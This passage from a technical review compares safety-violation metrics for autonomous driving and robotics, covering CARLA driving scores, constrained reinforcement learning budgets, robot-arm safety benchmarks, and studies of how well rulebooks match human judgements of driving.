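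Neither version of the score accounts for how hard a collision is. Brushing a parked car at walking pace counts the same as hitting it at 70 km/h, so braking before an unavoidable collision doesn't reduce the penalty for it. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) describe one source of light contact, a planner that sometimes grazes an obstacle because it returns to its lane too early. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* argues more broadly that existing metrics generally can't compare the severity of different failures, and proposes scores for lane centring, weaving, speeding and collisions.

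Dividing by distance gives the normalised score a different weakness. A car that completes a 10 km route but hits two pedestrians scores 25 under version 2.0 and 33 under version 2.1, but 87 under the normalised score with CARLA's original factors. In their experiment, Zimmerlin and colleagues multiplied every factor by 0.2 to keep the results in a similar range to the official scores. That lowers the 87 to 63, which is still far above both official scores.

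The normalised score also favours short drives somewhat. Suppose a model hits no vehicles in half of all kilometres and two in each of the others, an average of one per kilometre. With the reduced factor of 0.12, its coefficient averages 0.51 over single kilometres but is 0.12 over a long route. This may be why the version of TransFuser++ that stopped early had a coefficient of 0.18 and the one that kept going had 0.07. The change was meant to make finishing the route score higher than stopping early, and it still did in both comparisons.

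### Scores reported since the change

CARLA's developers advise against comparing results from versions 2.0 and 2.1 because the penalties in 2.1 are generally milder. Some papers from 2025 and 2026 use the old formula and others use the new one, so a "driving score" is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies the formula.

The old product remains common. *SimLingo* (2025) uses it, and so does *SafeDrive* (2026) on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 m long. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) still presented the product as the leaderboard's protocol in August 2026, more than a year after the change.

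This does little harm on Bench2Drive. Stopping early helps a car's score only if it would otherwise have something like two collisions within 150 m, and the two formulas give nearly the same score on routes with at most one infraction. How a paper handles slow driving matters more. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 if slow driving multiplies the penalty and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own protocol, which reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. For comparison, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between the best and fifth-best published methods at about 2 points.

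Many papers add a *success rate*, the share of routes completed without any infraction. The best model in *LEAD* has a driving score of 95.2 on Bench2Drive but a success rate of 86.8 percent. The difference may simply be due to failed routes still earning points. To match both figures, they must average about 64 points, roughly what remains after a single collision. Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute the difference to infractions near the end of a route, which they say have little impact, but the formula applies an infraction's penalty to the whole score wherever it happens.

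The success rate can also distinguish drivers with nearly equal driving scores. PDM-Lite scores 97.0 and the rule-based driver from *LEAD* scores 96.8, but PDM-Lite fails on 7.7 percent of routes and the *LEAD* driver on 3.4 percent. The *LEAD* driver's few failed routes must have scored close to zero, which would happen if it got stuck early.

Several researchers prefer the normalised score on long routes. Nguyen and colleagues report both the normalised score and the old driving score on the validation routes, but only the old score on shorter routes. Their new model has a normalised score of 4.04 and its predecessor 2.12, although the new model completes 40 percent of each route and its predecessor 50 percent. Gerstenecker and colleagues also use the normalised score only on the validation routes. Their planner scores 28.6 and PDM-Lite 61.55, even though both complete over 90 percent of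 the distance, so nearly all of the gap comes from infractions.

Koran and colleagues use the 2.1 formula without early stopping. They tested on the validation routes because the official test server was inactive. Adding a collision detector to TransFuser++ raised its score from 4.44 to 5.07 (p = 0.016 over 20 routes). The 4.44 comes from different runs than those of Zimmerlin and colleagues, who had scored TransFuser++ on the same routes at 1.08 under the old formula and 2.12 on the normalised scale.

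## Violating steps in learned policies and robot arms

Many robots learn how to move by trial and error, and the violation metric then shapes what they learn. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called a policy chooses each action, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. *Constrained* reinforcement learning adds a cost for breaking safety rules and a budget for that cost. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

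E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where cₜ is the cost at step t, T is the number of steps in a run, d is the budget and E is the average over all runs.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning, which limits unsafe behavior separately from the reward, as the standard way to specify safety. If engineers instead subtract a penalty from the reward, they have to guess its weight before training, and too large a weight may produce a robot that learns nothing. OpenAI released the accompanying test environments as *Safety Gym* in 2019. They include 18 benchmark tasks in which a simulated robot pursues a goal among obstacles, with a new random layout for every run.

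*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a successor that extends these tasks, created partly because the software connecting the original to its physics engine stopped receiving updates after 2021. Its robots incur costs for entering hazard areas, touching pillars or knocking into fragile vases.

### What a budget of 25 violating steps permits

A common cost function assigns 1 to each violating step and 0 to every other step, so the total counts the violating steps. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scores contact with a pillar this way. The standard budget in Safety-Gymnasium is 25, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). At a cost of 1 per violating step, this budget allows a robot to average 25 violating steps per run, or 2.5 percent of a 1,000-step run.

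If breaking the rule saves time, the policy with the highest reward uses the whole budget of violating steps. Suppose the budget is 25 steps, and eight hazard areas lie between a robot and its goals, each taking 5 steps to cross. The policy crosses five of them and goes around the other three. Going around all eight would be safer, but the robot gets no extra reward for staying below 25.

The count of violating steps ignores how deep the robot goes into a hazard, so the robot may as well cross through the middle. Moving faster also reduces the count for each hazard, as in the opposite-lane example, so a robot that moves twice as fast can cross twice as many hazards on the same budget of violating steps.

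A budget on the average also allows a few very bad runs. If 25 of 1,000 runs broke the rule at every one of their 1,000 steps and the other 975 never broke it, the average would still be exactly 25 violating steps per run. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes more generally that even the best policy under such a budget can violate the limit on individual trajectories.

Discounting loosens the budget further. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the reward or cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, and Ji and colleagues define their costs this way too. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps into the run counts about a third as much as one at the start. In a 1,000-step run, a robot could obey the rule for the first 138 steps, break it for the remaining 862 and have a discounted cost just under 25. Applying the budget to the undiscounted sum of costs avoids this.

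Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*) criticize expected total cost for treating rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. They propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of costly steps in each run and averaging that over runs. A run with 25 violating steps in a row scores 25, while a run with 25 isolated ones scores 1. This measure helps describe how a robot behaves during training, but using it as a training target would reward brief returns to safety, as would the lane scores that count only the longest departure.

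A count budget can limit how many runs contain a violation, but only if it is far below 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns each unsafe step a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step a cost of −δ/(T + 1), over a run of T + 1 steps, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. The small credits add up to δ, so without discounting the requirement is simply

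E[number of unsafe steps] ≤ δ.

A run with any violation has at least one unsafe step, so if the average number of unsafe steps per run is at most δ, the share of runs with a violation is also at most δ. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of runs are free of violations. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee. However, the condition is stricter than necessary when violations last many steps. If 99 percent of runs have no violations and the other 1 percent have 50 unsafe steps each, the average is 0.5, ten times the limit.

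### Limiting the worst step of a run

The simplest way to make depth matter is to let the cost grow with it. For hazards, Zhao and colleagues use the excess,

c = max(0, R − r),

where R is the radius of the hazard and r is the robot's distance from its centre. The total is then the integrated excess, in metres times steps. But a budget on this total is still an allowance to spend, and it still applies only on average.

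Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the largest cost in a run, which is the peak. Their difficulty was that the standard methods of reinforcement learning work with sums. They get around it by recording the largest cost so far, M, and adding to it only when a step exceeds it:

D = max(0, c − M).

If the costs at five successive steps are 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3, the additions are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0. They sum to 5, the largest cost. The method requires the expected sum of the additions to stay below a limit.

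Zhao and colleagues compared this method with several others, including constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected total cost. The table gives the average cost per run after training.

| Task | No constraint | Limit on total | Limit on worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Swimming robot, 4 hazards | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
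| Drone, 8 hazards in the air | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Point robot, 4 pillars | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.48 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

The worst-step method has the lowest cost in every row, usually with little loss of reward. The biggest loss among these tasks was with eight pillars, where its reward was about 9 percent lower than that of constrained policy optimisation. Each figure averages only two training runs, which may be why limiting the total appears to have made the drone less safe than having no limit.

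Zhao and colleagues set every limit to zero, so their experiment is weaker evidence about how robots use an allowance than it seems. Costs are never negative, so an average total of zero and an average worst step of zero both require that the robot never breaks the rule. The two methods therefore had the same target behaviour, and the worst-step version got closer to it. If the limits were above zero, a limit on the total would allow short, deep violations, while a limit on the worst step would let the robot stay at the permitted depth for the whole run.

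The cost of touching a pillar is either 0 or 1 at each step, so the expected worst-step cost is the share of runs in which the robot touches a pillar. With four pillars, the worst-step method averaged 0.0064 contact steps per run, so at most about one run in 150 included a contact. Constrained policy optimisation averaged 0.55 contact steps per run, which could come from brief contacts in about half of all runs or from long contacts in a few.

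Measuring cost per step instead of per run can reverse a comparison between methods. Under the worst-step method, a simulated humanoid had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per run than under several alternatives. Zhao and colleagues explain that it took more cautious paths around the hazards, so its runs had more steps in which to incur costs.

The worst-step limit is itself an average over runs, so rare deep violations can still get through. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, address this by also limiting the variance. They require

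mean of the worst step + k × variance of the worst step ≤ limit,

where a larger k gives more protection. Suppose one policy goes 1 cm into a hazard in every run, and another goes 1 m in once every 100 runs and otherwise obeys. Both have a mean worst step of 0.01 m. With k = 10 and a limit of 0.05, the first scores 0.01 and passes. The second has a variance of about 0.01, scores 0.11 and fails.

Newer methods tend to drop averages over the run. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them insufficient for problems like collision avoidance, where a single violation can be catastrophic. *Safe Score Matching* and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) require the robot to stay within the limit at every step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) allows violations while the robot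 is learning, but adds up only the positive excesses, so safe steps can't offset unsafe ones.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) checks only whether the lowest safety value from now on is negative. The engineer then doesn't have to choose a budget, and the robot has an easier quantity to learn than a long sum of future costs. As with yes-or-no rules in planning, the drawback is that the constraint can't rank actions once a violation is unavoidable.

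### A highway planner rewarded for robustness

Training can also reward a car for how far it is from breaking a rule. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used robustness, the signed score from temporal logic, as the reward for a highway planner. They were addressing planners' limited foresight, since a planner that looks 2 seconds ahead can't react to a violation 2.1 seconds away. For example, a car may start to overtake a long truck when its planner can't yet detect that the car won't get back into the right lane before a no-overtaking sign.

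They trained a neural network to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation and added this estimate to the planner's cost function. The planner still handled physical limits and collision checks. The training data were 100 recorded scenes from German highways, each with a no-overtaking sign inserted at a random place. They trained separately for three rules: keep a safe distance, be in the rightmost lane at the sign, and don't drive faster than traffic further left.

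In the clearest result, a sign stood 300 m along the road. A planner without the network began to rate positions in the left lane lower at 250 m, when the sign came within its 50 m detection range. The trained version started at about 230 m, and earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs more room to get back. At 25 m/s, the extra 20 m gives 0.8 seconds more warning.

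It is unclear whether the car then broke fewer rules. Huang and colleagues conclude that their planner outperforms the one without learning, but their evidence is maps of estimated values and training curves, not violation rates. The curves are hard to interpret as compliance. Average reward for the safe-distance rule fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there, while average reward for the sign rose from near zero to about 300. Both totals also include a reward for progress, which has a weight of 8, compared with 10 for the rule.

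Positive robustness counts towards the total, so good moments can offset bad ones, which can't happen with the excess. A robust car also earns reward just by staying on the road. Huang and colleagues noticed a related effect. The estimated value of a situation fell as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained to earn reward. They added the progress reward to correct this.

### Whether, how deeply and for how long

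Tests of robot arms usually record only whether the robot completed its task. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) rescored 24 *vision-language-action models*, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (mostly tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchens). They left the tasks unchanged and checked up to eight limits afterwards, depending on the task. The limits included a contact force of 200 N, a displacement of 5 mm for objects the robot should leave alone, and a tilt of 15° for an object it is carrying.

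Fan and colleagues report the share of runs that break at least one limit, and a severity score for how deeply they break it. For each limit, the depth of the violation is

min(1, largest excess / (severe value − limit)).

For each of the three limits above, the severe value is twice the limit. A contact of 201 N therefore has a depth of 0.005, one of 300 N has a depth of 0.5, and any contact of 400 N or more has a depth of 1. A run's score is its largest depth over all the limits. A policy's severity score is the average of its runs' scores, with safe runs counting as 0.

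This score is the peak violation, capped at 1. The cap puts newtons, millimetres and degrees on a common scale from 0 to 1, but it also acts like an open-ended top severity band, since 4,000 N counts the same as 400 N. Because the run's score is the maximum over the limits, a robot that has already hit a cabinet at 400 N can tip over its cup without making the score worse. Fan and colleagues point out that equally deep violations aren't necessarily equally harmful.

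To measure duration, they reconstructed every 0.05-second step of 22,500 runs. The last two columns give medians over the runs that broke the limit.

| Limit | Benchmark | Runs that broke it (%) | Steps in violation (%) | Longest stretch (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | LIBERO | 12.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Contact force | RoboCasa-365 | 40.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Displacement | LIBERO | 9.7 | 31.1 | 42 |
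| Displacement | RoboCasa-365 | 4.7 | 19.6 | 47 |
| Tilt | LIBERO | 13.4 | 7.1 | 24 |
| Tilt | RoboCasa-365 | 46.9 | 17.0 | 57 |

Excessive forces typically last between 50 and 200 milliseconds, while displaced or tilted objects stay that way for one to three seconds. A score based on duration would therefore give the forces almost no weight. Suppose one robot hits a shelf with 500 N for a single step, and another nudges a salt shaker 6 mm and leaves it there for 45 steps. The two can be compared by dividing each excess by the distance between the limit and the severe value, without applying the ceiling.

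| Metric | 500 N for 1 step | 6 mm for 45 steps | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (s) | 0.05 | 2.25 | Nudge |
| Integrated excess (s) | 0.075 | 0.45 | Nudge |
| Squared excess over time (s) | 0.11 | 0.09 | Impact |
| Peak | 1.5 | 0.2 | Impact |

The nudge is 45 times as bad as the impact when measured by duration, and still six times as bad when measured by integrated excess. In the power family, the impact ranks as worse only above a power of about 1.9. A force limit exists mainly to prevent damage, which can happen in an instant, so the peak is the better measure.

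Duration is also a doubtful measure of displacement. Fan and colleagues measure how far an object is from where it started, so a salt shaker that the robot has pushed stays in violation unless something pushes it back. The duration therefore mostly reflects how early in the run the push happened. A nudge in the first second scores far worse than the same nudge just before the end, although the shaker has moved equally far. A time-based score suits tilt better, since a cup that stays tilted can keep spilling.

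The shortest force violations may partly be artifacts of the simulator, which resolves contact once per step, smooths out brief impacts and can misestimate their size. Fan and colleagues therefore rescored the runs, counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps, similar to the delay setting in Foretellix's speed checker. This removed 64 percent of the force violations on LIBERO and 30 percent on RoboCasa-365. Among the 15 LIBERO policies that complete more than 90 percent of their tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 18–28 percent to 10–22 percent.

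The basic problem that the benchmark is meant to expose also appeared in a small trial on a real arm, where four of the 26 runs in which the arm completed its task were unsafe.

### Rankings that change with the measure

Four policies started from the same conditions on RoboCasa-365, so their results can be compared directly. The last column is the severity score divided by the share of unsafe runs.

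| Policy | Completed (%) | Unsafe (%) | Completed but unsafe (%) | Severity score | Average severity of unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 32.4 | 55.9 | 12.3 | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| π₀.₅ | 42.3 | 48.8 | 19.8 | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 0.268 | 0.45 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4 | 46.9 | 24.0 | 0.222 | 0.47 |

Of the four policies, RLDX-1 breaks a limit least often, π₀.₅ has the lowest severity score, and π₀ has the fewest runs that are completed but unsafe. That last figure makes π₀ look safer than it is, because π₀ fails two-thirds of its tasks and so completes few runs. Its violations are also the most severe. GR00T-N1.5 breaks limits slightly more often than π₀, but less severely.

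Task completion is an even worse guide to safety. In a separate group of five policies, completion ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49 and 52 percent. The policy that completed the most tasks of all nine ranked sixth on safety.

Some of the differences in severity come from limits that are either broken or not, with no measure of how far. A robot arm that touches itself scores 1, however light the contact. On LIBERO, the policy OpenVLA-7B ranks 13th of 18 by its share of safe runs but 16th by severity. The arm touched itself in about 7 percent of runs, and those runs account for 0.07 of the policy's severity score of 0.174.

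The results also depend on the choice of limit. Raising the force limit from 200 to 500 N increases the average share of safe runs on RoboCasa-365 from 49 to 77 percent, and lowering it to 100 N reduces the share to 26 percent. Across six moderate changes to the limits, the rankings of policies by severity changed least. Requiring forces to last two steps changed the rankings more than most of these changes did. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the new order agreed with the old at 0.72 for safe runs and 0.83 for severity. Fan and colleagues pool all the policies in their exposure figures, so these don't show how the policies would rank by duration.

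On some tasks, checking only whether a policy broke a limit doesn't distinguish between policies. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every completed run of every policy broke a limit. The task may force a violation, or the limit may not suit the task. Either way, telling a careful run from a rough one requires measuring how far or for how long each run exceeded the limit.

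Fan and colleagues also used their scores for training. They took 607 pairs of completed runs by π₀.₅ on one group of LIBERO tasks. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting state, and they trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three attempts, the share of unsafe runs fell from 15 to 9.2 percent, while task completion fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. The severity score fell from 0.107 to 0.060, almost entirely because fewer runs were unsafe. The average severity of the unsafe runs fell only from about 0.71 to 0.65. The training labels recorded only whether a run was safe, so they provided little training signal for making the remaining violations milder. Pairs of unsafe runs with different depths would have provided that signal.

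## Which violations people judge to be worse

A violation metric ranks drives from better to worse, and people can rank the same drives by watching them. If a study changes only the metric and keeps the rules and their priorities fixed, any change in agreement between the two rankings shows which metric is closer to human judgement. Hardly any studies have done this. Most test a whole rulebook, so their results don't show how much of the agreement comes from the metrics and how much from the choice and order of the rules.

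### Sixty-five annotators and 1,682 pairs of drives

The best-known collection of such judgements is *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021). It contains 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Sixty-five people with driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos of a car in the same scenario and picked the more reasonable drive. They made 40,560 choices over 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. The researchers combined these choices into a score for each drive and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the one people prefer.

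Experts wrote and ranked 14 rules without seeing the data. The scores for speeding and driving on the wrong side of the road grow with the duration and size of the violation. The score for leaving the lane grows with how far the car strays, the clearance scores grow as the car gets closer, and the collision scores grow with the severity of the impact.

Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with models trained on the annotators' choices, using the same 14 scores as input. Logistic regression adds up weighted differences in score, a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to them, and a random forest takes the most common prediction from many such trees. The last two columns cover pairs on which at most 60 percent of annotators agreed and pairs on which more than 90 percent did.

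| Model | Agreement, all pairs (%) | Annotators divided (%) | Annotators nearly unanimous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3 | 60.9 | 93.3 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1 | 54.3 | 90.4 |
| Rulebook with a small decision tree | 78.4 | 57.4 | 86.8 |
| Decision tree | 76.4 | 56.5 | 86.4 |

The rulebook needed the small tree because it couldn't rank 118 pairs, mostly ones where the choice depended on weighing clearance on the left against clearance on the right. On the other pairs, its rankings matched the annotators' 78.9 percent of the time, which is a good result for a rulebook that wasn't fitted to the data.

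The researchers also trained Bayesian networks, which use the pattern of violations to estimate the probability that people prefer one drive over the other. The input for each rule showed only which drive broke it more, not by how much. The rulebook performed about as well as all the interpretable models, including these networks, so the exact sizes of the scores may matter less here than how they rank the drives.

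The rulebook matched the combined preference on 78 percent of pairs, and the median annotator matched it on 84.1 percent. The annotator's figure isn't an upper limit, because a model can be less noisy than one person. Noise also can't explain the rulebook's errors on pairs where people nearly all agreed. It got about 13 percent of those wrong, which is around 100 pairs, or roughly a quarter of all its errors.

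### Where the rulebook and the annotators parted

In one pair of drives, the first passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gives the wrong-side rule higher priority, so it ranked the first drive as better, but all 14 annotators chose the second. Under strict priority, the rulebook's ranking would have been the same with any other metric for the wrong-side rule, or with severity bands that keep perfect compliance in a band of its own. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-priority rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

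A second pair of drives involved pedestrians beside the road. One changed lanes to keep the required distance and the other stayed in its lane. All 14 annotators preferred the one that stayed, which suggests the required distance was too large.

The third failure is in how the metric weighs speed against distance. Both cars came too close to pedestrians on the road. The slower car scored worse under the rulebook, but 33 of 34 annotators preferred its drive. The rule already required more clearance at higher speeds, but the increase was apparently too small.

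The earlier example of a required clearance, 0.5 m plus 0.1 m for each metre per second of speed, shows how this can happen. A car passing at 5 m/s with a 0.5 m gap is 0.5 m short, while one passing at 10 m/s with a 1.2 m gap is 0.3 m short. If each metre per second adds 0.3 m instead, the shortfalls become 1.5 m and 2.3 m, so the faster car scores worse.

Some disagreements came from rules missing from the rulebook, such as one about giving way at a crosswalk. More worryingly, the trained logistic regression and random forest models both ranked hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle in one pair. The rulebook can't produce that ranking, and 29 of 34 annotators agreed with the rulebook. A higher percentage of agreement with annotators therefore doesn't make a model safer to use.

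Helou and colleagues tested one rulebook with one metric per rule, so their results can't show that a different metric would do better. The overall figure also depends only partly on the metrics, because the sizes of the scores matter only when the most important rule broken is the same in both drives. The dataset is even weaker evidence on speeding, because people find it hard to judge speed from a simulated video.

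### A maximum replaced by a sum

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) did change the metric. The scores for its benchmark's 19 rules together use most of the quantities discussed so far.

| Rule | Violation score | Closest quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | square of the largest excess | peak |
| Clearance | largest missing distance, over all moments and road users | peak |
| Correct side of the road | area of the car on the wrong side, summed over the steps | integrated excess |
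| Lane keeping | number of steps with any part of the car outside its lane | violating instants |

According to its documentation, ScenicRules lets users combine the excess at each time step by taking either the maximum or the sum. Its example rules for speed and proximity both use the maximum. The speed rule doesn't square the excess, but squaring wouldn't change how drives rank, since the drive with the larger peak also has the larger squared peak.

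Chang and colleagues tested their rules on the preferences from the 2021 dataset rather than collecting new judgements. They left out the rules on progress and comfort because of the dataset's limitations. Their rulebook agreed with people on 80.9 percent of pairs. Adjusting thresholds such as the required clearance raised this to 81.8 percent, a gain well within the variation between test runs.

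The newer lane rule counts steps, while the older one measured how far the car strayed. The newer speed rule ignores duration, which the older one included. The two rulebooks still matched the same annotators' judgements almost equally often. They also differ in their rules and priorities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, but it gives no sign that either way of scoring these rules is far from human judgement.

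For a cleaner comparison, the researchers changed one definition at a time and kept everything else.

| Version | Agreement (%) | Preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97 | |
| Vehicle clearance summed instead of taking the maximum | 80.92 | 6 |
| Vehicles sorted into front, left and right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63 | 23 |
| Wrong side checked only at the car's centre | 78.95 | 69 |

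The second row is the only direct test here of one aggregation against another, and it shows practically no difference. Switching from maximum to sum changed the rulebook's choice on only six of the 1,682 pairs, so even if the annotators had sided with the sum every time, agreement would have risen by less than 0.4 points. Because so few pairs in the dataset force a choice between one deep violation and many slight ones, the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent between them.

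A better test would use pairs of drives that the maximum and the sum rank differently. One drive could pass a parked car 0.5 m too close for one step, and the other 0.1 m too close for ten steps. The second drive is better by the maximum (0.1 against 0.5), but the first is better by the sum (0.5 against 1.0).

The last row changes what counts as a violation. If only the car's centre matters, a car can hang almost half its width over the line without a penalty, as in the early planner that labelled the car's position by a single point. About three-quarters of the preferences that changed went against the annotators. People apparently object to a car that is only partly on the wrong side, at least when the two drives don't differ in some more important way.

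Changing priorities had a larger effect than changing any of these definitions. When Chang and colleagues chose a separate order of rule groups for each scenario, agreement rose to between 85 and 86 percent. They appear to have used the same labels to choose and score each order. With about 18 pairs per scenario and 24 possible orders, some of that gain is probably overfitting.

In one of those scenarios, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default rulebook favours a sharp manoeuvre to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the violation. No aggregation of the missing distance can capture this distinction, since a maximum or a sum is the same whoever moved closer. The researchers suggest separating violations that the car causes from those that others cause, much as the first rulebooks paper did for collisions.

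### Nudging past a truck

The reason for a violation can matter to people as much as its size. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), a widely used rule-based score, conflicts with human judgement. EPDMS grades planned trajectories about 4 seconds long. It multiplies penalties for serious faults, such as collisions, by a weighted average of scores for progress, comfort, lane keeping and similar qualities.

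The benchmark's lane score is 0 if a car is more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for more than 2 seconds, and 1 otherwise. A car that is 0.6 m off centre for 2.1 seconds fails, while one that is 1.5 m off for 1.9 seconds passes. Trained human drivers average only 0.90 and 0.87 on the benchmark's two sets of recorded scenes, and they often fail because they moved over to get around something.

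Song and colleagues paired the human's trajectory with an alternative that did better on lane keeping but worse on progress, or the reverse. The human's trajectory was judged better in 608 of 663 such pairs. Over all 1,166 test pairs, including some that differed only in progress, EPDMS agreed with the labels 41.4 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. But the researchers had deliberately picked pairs that were hard for EPDMS, and a single annotator, the main author, labelled all of them.

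A follow-up from Nvidia, *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), uses a larger set of judgements. The researchers searched recordings of human driving for segments with low rule-based scores and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. They cut the labelled segments into 33,577 two-second windows, of which 15.3 percent were failures.

In two of their examples, the car crosses into the opposite lane. The annotators called it reasonable when the car nudged left across a double yellow line because a truck had stopped in front of it, but unreasonable when the car drove in the opposite lane "too long". Duration evidently mattered in the second case. But the examples also differ in whether the car had a good reason to cross, so they can't show how many seconds people would accept, or whether people would mind a deeper crossing more than a longer one. The annotators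 also called it unreasonable to cut a corner through the opposite lane on a left turn, which normally takes only a moment.

DriveJudge handles context by switching rules off. A model that reads camera images and a map selects which of seven rules are relevant, and ordinary formulas then score the trajectory on those. For the truck, it could switch off the rules on lane keeping and driving direction. Once a rule is off, it penalizes neither a one-second crossing nor a ten-second one, so any limit on duration has to come from the model's selection of rules rather than from the formulas.

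| Test | EPDMS | DriveCritic | DriveJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling reasonable from unreasonable driving (AUC, %) | 57.67 | not tested | 78.90 |
| Choosing the preferred trajectory (%) | 56.50 | 76.33 | 82.83 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so random scoring would give 50. The comparison puts EPDMS at a disadvantage, because the clips came from segments where its rules gave human drivers low scores. Its AUC on everyday traffic could be quite different.

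The second test reuses the pairs from Song and colleagues, except for 304 that Sun and colleagues removed because they considered them too ambiguous to have a right answer. EPDMS matched the label on about 483 pairs before the removal and about 487 after it. If both teams calculated the score in the same way, EPDMS had disagreed with the label on nearly all of the removed pairs. Much of its poor result in the original test may therefore have come from pairs on which reasonable people could differ.

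Song and colleagues trained a model to pick the better trajectory, and Sun and colleagues changed which rules apply without changing any rule's formula. Their results support taking context into account, but neither study compared violation metrics, so they can't show whether a graded lane score would have matched people's judgments better than the pass-or-fail one.

### Whether people notice duration

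People rating an experience afterwards tend to give more weight to its most striking moments than to how long it lasted, which psychologists call *duration neglect*. If annotators do this when they compare drives, their preferences will depend more on the peak violation than on the integrated excess.

*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people who watched short motorway clips to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell within each clip. Two clips had nearly the same peak, 5.41 and 5.11 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first, the car followed another closely throughout, and the average risk was also 5.41. In the second, the car ahead braked and the risk soon passed, so the average was 2.78.

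The researchers say the pattern is consistent with duration neglect. However, they had told participants to rate the most dangerous moment of each clip, so anyone following the instructions would give similar ratings to clips with similar peaks. The study also measured how risky a scene felt and did not compare any violation metrics.

Even if people neglect duration, engineers don't have to. A car that tailgates for a minute is at risk from sudden braking by the driver ahead for ten times as long as one that tailgates for 6 seconds. A metric that ignored duration might match the annotators' judgments and still be a worse measure of danger.

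### How far drivers depart from the rules

Recordings of traffic capture what drivers do, which avoids the problems of asking people. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* found fairly high compliance with speed limits and also measured following distance in American traffic. It set the required gap to the vehicle ahead at 3 seconds and calculated a score by dividing the actual gap by the required one, capping the result at 1.

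| Rule | Average score | Strict compliance | Larger departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance | 0.867 | just over half of drivers | about a fifth score below 0.75 |
| Speed limit | 0.967 | a little over 60 percent of the time | very few score below 0.75 |

For distance, a score of 0.75 means a gap of 2.25 seconds. The speed score is the limit divided by the speed, so 0.75 means driving a third over the limit, although the paper says a quarter. The speed figures exclude vehicles below 80 percent of the limit, most of which were in queues or parked. Including them would have raised measured compliance without any change in driving.

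*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) examined four other collections of recordings. About 1 to 6 percent of road users exceeded 14 m/s, roughly 50 km/h, which the researchers used as a general urban limit. Some speeds in one collection approached 100 m/s, which can only be sensor error. A metric based on the peak would count such an error as a real speed.

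The figures for cyclists depend heavily on the denominator. At most 0.04 percent of all road users came within 1.5 m of a cyclist to the side, but most road users never met a cyclist. At least a quarter of the sideways distances that the researchers recorded near cyclists were below 1.5 m in every collection except one.

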